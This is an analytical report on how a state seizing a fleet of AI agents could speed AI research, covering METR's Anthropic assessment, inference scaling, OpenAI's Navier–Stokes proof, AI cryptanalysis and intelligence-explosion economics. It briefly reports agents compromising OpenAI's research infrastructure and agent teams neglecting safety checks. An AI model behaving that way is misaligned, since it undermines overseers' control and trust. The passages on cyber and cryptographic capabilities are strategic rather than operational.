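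OpenAI's success rates are more informative. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks whose later outcomes could be traced, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed at least one human intervention. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and expects that system to work under human supervision too.

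Staff surveys give higher numbers but are less reliable. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticized the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people struggle to estimate such effects accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives another reason for doubt. Its guess is that the overall pace of AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, so a real fourfold gain should already have been obvious.

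### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

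METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speedup was due to AI. It measured improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. It compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | New rate of progress compared with the old |
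|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also possible |

A rate of 1.9 means Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in one year. METR offers two explanations for why the rate is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

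METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but calls that estimate substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, AI contributed about 0.7 of the increase from 1 to 1.9, so without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR is more confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. That finding should be applied to a breakout with care, because Anthropic was training new models throughout the period. The evidence for faster progress comes from scores on successive models, so it can't show that research would lead to progress for a state that never trained a new one.

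METR also found that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon. The measured acceleration may also apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade. The measurement mostly leaves out deciding what to do when nobody can yet score the result, which is the part of research a state would most want to automate.

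Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment for the central conclusion, and the METR team had some internal disagreements. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

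Anthropic also gave METR a different account from the one it gave the public. Its public report in August said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version called it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A foreign government that relied on the public report would have underestimated how far automated research had progressed at Anthropic.

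### Checking the agents' work

A state would have to organize its many copies of a model into teams, and teams of agents can act less safely than one agent working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which also occurs in groups of people when each person assumes that somebody else will deal with a problem. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help.

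Research depends on checking at least as much as programming does. If one team of agents accepts a false result because nobody reran the test, a hundred other teams may build on it before anyone notices. Agents shared findings successfully in Anthropic's April experiment, but they had an automatic score to expose bad ideas. A fleet without such scores would need to assign some of its copies to checking results.

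### What a state would get

Almost all of this evidence comes from AI working beside some of the world's most experienced AI researchers. Those researchers also tend to have better models than anyone else because, as CSET notes, companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Mink argues in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access and large inference budgets could widen the companies' lead. A state that took over the fleet with the developer's cooperation would get the unreleased models, the staff and the internal tools, while a state with only chips and downloadable weights would get much less.

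The age of the model could make a large difference. In May 2026, Epoch AI rated the best open model about level with GPT-5's performance nine months earlier. If open models are still nine months behind, the best of them in December 2026 match the leading models of about March, when Anthropic's AI was completing only 1 percent of research work with high-level supervision. This comparison is rough and probably understates open models' abilities. Some of the rise to 26 percent must have come from staff learning to delegate and building better tools, and a state could copy those methods without the newest weights.

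Experts would be harder to replace. Suppose a fleet runs a million agents, each completing one task a day that would take a person four to eight hours. If half the tasks need one human intervention, as OpenAI's data suggest, and each intervention takes ten minutes, the project needs about 10,000 people working full-time to help agents that get stuck. GovAI estimates that only thousands of researchers work on frontier AI today. A project with 200 experts could properly supervise about 20,000 agents at that rate. The other agents would have to work without help and succeed less often, or be supervised by people who know less than they do.

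Loose supervision also creates security risks. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. A government racing to finish before a rival noticed would be reluctant to stop for that long, and with few experts it might not discover such a problem.

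A small group of experts would best spend its time turning research problems into automatically scored tasks for the fleet to work on. If the state leaves the model's weights unchanged, suitable tasks include writing faster code for running the model and better software for organizing agents, because tests on the existing model can measure both. If it also does small training runs, agents could test many new training methods on small models. Those tests can mislead, however. In Anthropic's April result, a method that closed 97 percent of the gap in small models didn't transfer cleanly to large ones. A state that avoided large training runs couldn't directly check which of its discoveries had the same problem.

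## How much can more thinking time achieve with the model unchanged?

A state that does no training can still get better results from a model by using more computation on each problem. In research published in July 2026, Anthropic used a finished model this way to find new weaknesses in cryptographic methods. In September, about 10,000 agents at OpenAI solved a famous mathematics problem, though OpenAI was still training the model they ran on. Extra computation has helped much less on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

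### Ways to use more inference

The simplest method is longer reasoning. Before answering, the model writes out intermediate steps, and each step becomes part of the text it works from. It can try an approach, find a contradiction and go back. A model can take in only so much text at once, so an agent on a long job periodically replaces its older text with a summary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used such summaries to let a single attempt run to up to 30 million tokens. The agent loses any detail a summary omits unless it saved that detail elsewhere.

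An operator can also run many attempts at the same problem and keep one that works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Attempts | Chance of a success if p is 1 in 100 | Chance of a success if p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% |
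| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A fleet can turn a tiny chance into near certainty this way, but only if something can pick out the successful attempt. Suppose a checking program accepts every correct answer and one in 1,000 wrong answers. If p is 1 in 100, a thousand attempts produce about ten correct answers and one wrong answer that passes. If p is 1 in 10,000, ten thousand attempts produce about one correct answer and ten wrong ones that pass, and somebody has to find the correct one among the eleven. More attempts increase both numbers in the same proportion, so harder problems need a more reliable checker.

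Repetition also stops helping once success is nearly certain, and it never helps if the model has no chance of solving the problem. Attempts by copies of one model aren't fully independent either, because a million copies may all make the same mistake if the model has learned something false about the problem.

Search goes further by checking partial solutions. If a proof has ten steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, a complete attempt succeeds about once in 1,024 tries. If the operator can check each step before the model goes on to the next, the model needs about two tries per step, or twenty in all.

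DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero shows how much search can add. According to Ord, the final version had an Elo rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and replies. Without search, the same weights had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. A player 2,130 Elo points ahead should lose only about one game in 200,000. Go suits search unusually well, because its rules are exact and a program can always tell who won.

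Teams of agents can combine all of these methods. They divide a problem, keep shared notes, run code to test ideas and criticize one another's work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two agents that investigated the same idea. One rejected it too early as infeasible, the other found a way to make it work, and they exchanged messages until they agreed.

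### Ord's exchange rate between inference and training

In early 2025, Ord offered a rule of thumb for comparing extra inference with extra training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

The rule draws on earlier studies, which found that using ten times as much compute for inference (one order of magnitude more) often improves performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much for pre-training. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

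Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. If an operator gives it 10,000 times the usual inference, or four orders of magnitude more, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model should then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. A hundredfold increase in inference would have the same effect as about 25 times the pre-training. That equals two years of growth at the pace of 2020 to 2024, when pre-training computation for leading models grew about fivefold a year.

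Ord also warned of plateaus, levels of performance that a technique can't exceed however much inference it uses. Getting past one can take researchers and engineers substantial work. In the October 2025 revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord adds that gains often stop after a few orders of magnitude more inference.

The height of the plateau depends partly on training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarizes Ord's later argument that reinforcement learning helps models mainly by letting them use longer outputs productively. If so, a state that doesn't change the weights can't improve the model's ability to use long reasoning. It can raise the plateau only through better tools, checkers and ways of organizing the agents.

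### Has the rule held?

Scaling laws for inference are much less firmly established than those for training (Osogami 2025, *AI Agents Should be Regulated*), and results depend heavily on the task and the model. The most direct test of Ord's rule comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla 2026), a MIRI fellowship project that used public results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached 70 percent with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

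Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, which would match Ord's coefficient of 0.7 almost exactly. But the two token counts behind that figure differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, which implies a coefficient nearer 0.9. Both coefficients fall within Ord's starting range.

The same data support Ord's warning. Returns to more tokens diminished for models from every half-year period, although newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores stopped rising. Models with more training scored higher at any given number of tokens. Ruiloba Portilla therefore doubts that inference could lift a 10^24 FLOP model to the level of a 10^27 FLOP model. However, the analysis doesn't cover repeated attempts with a checker, the method that a state with millions of copies could expand most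 easily.

A single coefficient also leaves out large differences between tasks. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training computation as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The larger model gained about five times as much from additional tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on another benchmark, tau2-bench. For hard technical problems, a state would want the most heavily trained model it could get, as well as the chips to run it for longer.

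Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured large gains from bigger token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tasks by about 25 percent. AISI also estimated that leading models with 2.5 million tokens could complete cybersecurity tasks that take humans roughly 2 hours with an 80 percent success rate, and that 50 million tokens raised this to 14 hours. In another AISI study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' performance in long attacks on simulated networks by up to 59 percent, and the researchers saw no plateau.

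AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate, so a state that wants ten such increases needs about a thousand times the budget.

Some of the improvement also comes from letting the model finish. AISI found that the number of tokens a task requires grows roughly with the time a skilled person would need. An agent uses millions of tokens on a one-hour task and billions on a week-long one. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this effect from true inference scaling, in which extra tokens buy a better result on the same task. Ord's rule concerns true inference scaling. A token budget that lets a model complete a week-long job is useful to a state, but it doesn't show that the model is as capable as one with more training.

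On the medical benchmark HealthBench, which grades a model's answers against criteria written by doctors, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI says this is because extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

Even with good feedback, long sessions lose their advantage over repeated separate attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial agents on fourteen open-ended problems, such as packing shapes together or speeding up code for AI chips. Each session could use 100 million tokens, and a program scored every solution. The paper compared the agents with making separate attempts and keeping the best, which gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in tokens. (If eleven attempts are equally promising, the best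 is ten times as likely to be among the first ten as to be the eleventh, and odds of ten to one correspond to 400 points.) Some agents improved faster than this at first, but by the end of the budget all four were improving more slowly than this across the whole set of problems.

On one packing problem, an agent with 100 million tokens did best when they were split across three separate sessions, rather than used in one long session or ten short ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that an agent commits to an approach early and has increasing difficulty abandoning it. Two specialized systems for improving solutions step by step had a head start on the same problem, but an ordinary coding agent caught up with them.

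Liu and colleagues examined programming contests that lasted 10 to 14 days and found that the leading human contestants' gains grew as the contest went on. When agents replayed one contest, their progress leveled off within runs of up to three days, and the top ten people overtook them. The comparison somewhat favors people, because contestants who improved late were more likely to finish in the top ten. It still suggests a real weakness in relying on a model with unchanged weights. An agent can keep notes on what it has tried, but the work does not update the model that reads them.

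So far, Ord's rule has roughly held across one order of magnitude of training, on a test with clear answers. None of these measurements confirms it across the four orders of magnitude of inference in Ord's example. A government that applied the rule to a problem without a good way to check answers would probably overestimate the model's performance.

### A Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours

Benchmarks give each agent millions of tokens, but in September 2026 OpenAI used about 130 billion to solve one problem. Its agents proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can develop speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether such a breakdown is possible.

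According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they sent one another 2.7 million messages. GPT-6 Astra, a different OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write and verify a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

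The agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI called significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had been training the model since August 28 and moved the agents to a newer version partway through the project. The result therefore shows what large-scale inference can do with a very strong model, but it isn't a pure example of what a model can do with its weights unchanged.

People chose the problem and managed the search. OpenAI's staff started the project after hearing a rumor that others had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They assigned some groups of agents to prove that solutions always stay smooth and others to prove that solutions can break down. About 100 agents then solved a related problem, for fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. In response, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium Prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new solution.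 They encouraged different groups to try different approaches, and later used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the best ideas and share them. Using separate groups resembles the remedy that Liu and colleagues' results suggest, since such groups are less likely to get stuck on one early choice.

The agents also relied heavily on methods developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Credit for the work is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, partly using OpenAI's models, and appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work. It says it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its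 products helped improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely.

OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The company used about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems it attempted. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that these would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price.

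A commandeered fleet could work on a much larger scale. Four million copies each writing 40 tokens per second, the low end of the earlier worked example for OpenAI's customer chips, would produce 130 billion tokens in about 14 minutes. They couldn't find the proof that quickly, because later steps depended on earlier ones. But they could run 400 projects of that size side by side, provided the model needed no more computation per token than the example assumes. The state would then need people or agents to notice which projects were making progress, as OpenAI's staff did when the related problem was solved.

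### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic's cryptography research, published in July 2026, is a better example of what a finished model can do. It used Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had already launched. One target was HAWK, a proposed digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers, which experts had reviewed for two years. In about 60 hours, and for roughly $100,000, a team of agents found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The researcher who supervised them was not an expert in that branch of cryptography and mostly gave project management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

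The other main target was a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. The model at first wrote that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. A researcher replied that models tend to treat such problems as impossible and need prompting, and the model rewrote its own setup to look for new ideas. Over the next three days it received only three substantive prompts, all urging it to keep looking for something hard and worth publishing. After writing a billion tokens, it had made the best known attack 200 to 800 times faster. Neither result endangers systems in use, because nobody has deployed HAWK and the AES attack doesn't work on the full cipher.

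The model found the improved AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check, because the researchers could run all of it and see whether it worked. The cryptographer Matthew Green draws the same distinction in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), and adds that a Lean proof helps with subtler results. Even then, an expert often has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. A state with few cryptographers could end up with hundreds of promising results and no quick way to tell which are right.

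On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced more serious findings. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a programming error won't remove them. The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

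The two companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and their statement does not describe how much the researchers guided the models. Outsiders also can't tell how much inference the work took, or whether the weights stayed fixed throughout. But the companies made their discoveries independently, which makes it more likely that a state with a comparable model could do the same. Both companies are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, though a government in control of the models could order those safeguards removed.

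### Which destabilizing capabilities could come this way?

A company has to spread its inference over millions of customers, but a state seeking a strategic advantage may need answers to only a few questions. Ord points out that someone who cares about a few tasks could use 100,000 times the normal inference on each. This would help the state most with questions whose answers it could check in private and with little effort.

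Software flaws meet that condition well. An agent can test a suspected flaw on a copy of the program, and a fleet of agents can discard millions of false leads without anyone reading them. Anthropic says Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in almost every piece of software it tried. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). A few days earlier, more than 100 companies had warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

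A decisive cyber capability, such as MIRI's example of a weapon that disables a nuclear arsenal, would be much harder to develop this way. The state might not have a copy of the rival's military software or the equipment it runs on, in which case its agents would have to practice on a reconstruction, and the first real test might be the attack itself. The rival can also use its own models to search for flaws in its software, and it has better access to the code. A fleet of agents is therefore more likely to give a state a stock of useful flaws that stop working once the rival fixes them than a dependable way to disarm an enemy.

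Cryptanalysis is at least as easy to check, since the state can encrypt a message and see whether an attack recovers it. A working attack on a widely used cipher could expose a rival's communications, including years of messages the state had intercepted and stored. That could upset the balance of power without disarming anyone. The state could read new messages only until the rival changed its cryptography, and the companies' announcement has given every government a reason to make that change quickly.

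Agents can search for military plans by playing out millions of simulated battles, but the rules of a war game are guesses about how weapons, commanders and weather behave. A search powerful enough to find brilliant plans will also find plans that work only because some of those guesses are wrong. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this problem because it practiced with the real rules of Go.

The weakest candidates depend on physical trials or on knowledge that nobody has written down. Agents could improve the analysis of sonar recordings that a navy already has, which might help it find submarines, but they couldn't learn how a new sensor performs in the ocean until somebody built it and tested it there. Missile defense needs test flights, and making advanced weapons relies on skills that technicians pass on in person. Agents could design better experiments and reduce failures, but building and testing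 hardware would still take the state months or years.

On present evidence, superintelligence is also unlikely to come from an unchanged model. It would have to surpass people in every strategically important activity, including those where feedback is slow or unreliable and extra inference has helped least. A state seeking superintelligence would need to use its fleet to help produce a better model.

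## How fast could the fleet's research advance, and what would slow it?

A fleet can help produce a better AI model by improving AI software: the model's design, the training method, the training data and the tools around the finished system. Better software gets more out of the same chips. Economists have a standard model of how such improvements accumulate, and its predictions for AI range from a burst of progress that fades within a year to acceleration that only physical limits would stop. Most versions of this economic model assume that developers soon build each improvement into a new AI model. A state avoiding large training runs could do that only partly.

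### Labor, experiments and harder ideas

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build on a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. In the version that researchers commonly apply to AI, progress depends on research labor, which people or AI can supply, and on experiment compute, the computing power for testing ideas. A third factor slows progress down. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. In symbols:

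growth rate of S = constant × L^a × C^b ÷ S^β

S is the level of the software. If S doubles, a developer needs half as much computation for the same result. L is research labor and C is experiment compute. The exponents a and b set how much each input matters. With a = 0.5, four times the labor doubles the pace of improvement. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, software that is four times as good improves at half the pace, unless labor or compute has grown.

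When AI does the research, S also affects L, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The extra labor multiplies the pace by 2^a, while the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. The ratio a/β is called the returns to software research, or r. Progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips if r is above 1, because the extra labor more than offsets the harder ideas, but each doubling takes longer than the last if r is below 1.

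Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, defines r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Its example is an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. The pace after that depends on how many papers each further doubling needs.

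| Doubling | Researchers | Papers needed, fading case | Time | Papers needed, accelerating case | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

The fading case corresponds to an r of about 0.6 and the accelerating case to about 1.7. If the accelerating pattern never stopped, the software would become infinitely good after eight months, but physical limits would end the pattern before then.

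Even if r is below 1, software can improve a lot before progress slows, and that might be enough for a state with one narrow goal. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. If r is 3 instead, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days.

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for related fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The historical data therefore can't establish whether r is above or below 1 for today's models.

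### Forethought's forecasts

A second Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimates how much progress would follow if AI fully took over AI research. Its simulations draw r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also assume that automation initially makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, and that software can become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before it reaches its limits.

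The paper gives about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. The chances of the same amounts of progress happening within four months are about 40 and 10 percent. A year of progress means a year at recent rates, with better software and more computing power each contributing half. Since the simulations hold computing power fixed, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress.

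These chances don't apply directly to a fleet running today's models. The simulations begin with AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times the labor. In August 2026, by contrast, AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision. The simulations also assume that nobody pauses the work to understand it or check that it is safe. The paper expresses little confidence in its exact numbers. The five AI researchers surveyed about the 900-fold increase in labor estimated that it would make overall progress 2 to 20 times as fast.

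### A hundred times the labor

Suppose a project gets 100 times as much research labor while its experiment compute stays the same. If the exponent on labor is 0.5, research goes ten times as fast, because the square root of 100 is 10.

How much this improves software depends on the ordinary rate of improvement. The computation needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That is about 2.5-fold a year. Davidson (2026) mentions rumors of tenfold annual gains at AI companies in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* At sixfold a year, which lies between the two, efficiency improves by 16 percent in an ordinary month. At ten times that pace, the first month brings ten ordinary months of progress and improves efficiency by a factor of 6^(10/12), or about 4.5.

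That result leaves out diminishing returns. If β is also 0.5, r equals 1, and the pace depends on whether the workforce improves along with the software. If every gain immediately produces more or better AI researchers, the added research capacity exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the pace stays at ten times normal. A 36-fold gain, equal to two ordinary years of progress, then takes 2.4 months. If the workforce doesn't improve, the gain in the first month is about threefold instead of 4.5-fold, and the 36-fold gain takes 6.7 months.

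The result is very different if labor and experiment compute are strict complements, meaning that each is useless without a fixed amount of the other. A delivery company with one truck can make no more deliveries at a time with a hundred drivers than with one. If the project was already using all of its experiment compute, the added researchers could not run any more experiments, and the first month would bring only the ordinary 16 percent.

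### Why a twofold speedup takes tenfold labor

METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which gives some indication of how much labor AI already supplies. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backward from this finding in three steps.

Overall progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If AI speeds up only the software, software has to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. If each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four would require three from software, because training compute would still contribute one. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

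Labor is also only one input to software research. If research speed grows with the square root of labor (an exponent of 0.5), making software research two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor. Redwood Research earlier guessed that researchers working about five times as fast would double overall progress, and that fivefold figure falls within this range.

The last step accounts for improvements becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy ones sooner, so sustaining a doubled pace for several months takes more labor than reaching it did. Cotra estimates roughly tenfold but calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speedup of about twelvefold, though people are poor judges of their own productivity.

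The answer depends heavily on the exponent. Making software research go 2.5 times as fast would take less than four times the labor if the exponent is 0.7 and about 21 times if it is 0.3, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

Cotra also stresses that tenfold labor here means each researcher gets ten days of work done per day. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and would often duplicate work. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. A commandeered fleet mostly supplies more copies at the same speed, so a hundred times the copies would probably fall well short of the hundredfold labor in the example above.

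### Could a shortage of experiments hold the researchers back?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and experiment compute, which measures how well one can replace the other. An elasticity above 1 means that more or better researchers can make up for scarce compute. Below 1, scarce compute eventually limits progress however many researchers there are, and at 0 the two are strict complements. The formula with exponents has an elasticity of exactly 1.

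Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of their model. The elasticity was 2.58 when they measured compute by the number of operations, but −0.10 when they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two versions disagree because the price of compute relative to researchers' time fell in one and rose in the other. Over the decade, a computing operation became much cheaper relative to researchers' time, and companies shifted their spending toward compute. Buyers do this when a cheaper input can replace an expensive one. But the largest models grew so fast that the relative price of a nearly full-size experiment rose. By this measure, companies were shifting their spending toward the input that was becoming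 more expensive, which suggests that researchers' time couldn't replace it.

The data cover only 27 company-years, too few to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That amounts to assuming that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also insecure, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, from above the threshold to below it, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

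AI researchers' guesses suggest that additional researchers can substitute for compute. In interviews for the *AI 2027* forecast, researchers thought they would progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a researcher with a hundredth of the compute would work at 36 percent of the original speed. A hundred such researchers sharing the original compute would make 36 times as much progress as one researcher using all of it, if none of their work overlapped. Nobody has tried this at a leading company, so the estimate rests on the researchers' intuition.

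METR's finding is also evidence against AI labor and experiment compute being strict complements. If experiments had rigidly limited progress, more AI labor could not have made much difference unless experiment compute also grew unusually fast. Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence that the published part doesn't rule out such growth.

The dispute is largely about whether small experiments can replace large ones. If a test at one-thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, the compute for one full-size experiment is enough for a thousand tests, and researchers have plenty to do. Forethought argues that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments as research advances. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't help if every experiment has to match the latest models, because those models use the same better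 algorithms and improve just as much.

### Duplicated work

A million copies of one model have the same training and tend to have the same ideas. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding agents and compute to a problem brings more loss and repetition, so AI research would speed itself up less than the simple models predict. Overlapping work lowers the exponent on labor in the formula. If the exponent falls from 0.5 to 0.25, a hundredfold increase in labor makes research 3.2 times as fast instead of ten times.

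Naam (2026) concludes from the available experiments in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that more agents help a project finish many problems sooner but do much less to help it solve hard ones. Naam also cites OpenAI figures showing that researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the number of experiments measured progress, the exponent on AI labor would be about 0.1, and six times as many agents would speed up research by only 20 percent.

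That is probably too pessimistic. Agents also use tokens to write code, analyze results and decide which experiments to skip, and good planning makes each experiment more valuable. The number of experiments also depends on how many chips are free to run them. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project shows that thousands of well-organized agents can be useful on a single hard problem.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

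Some improvements barely help small models but help large ones a lot. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson supposes that mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its weights for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

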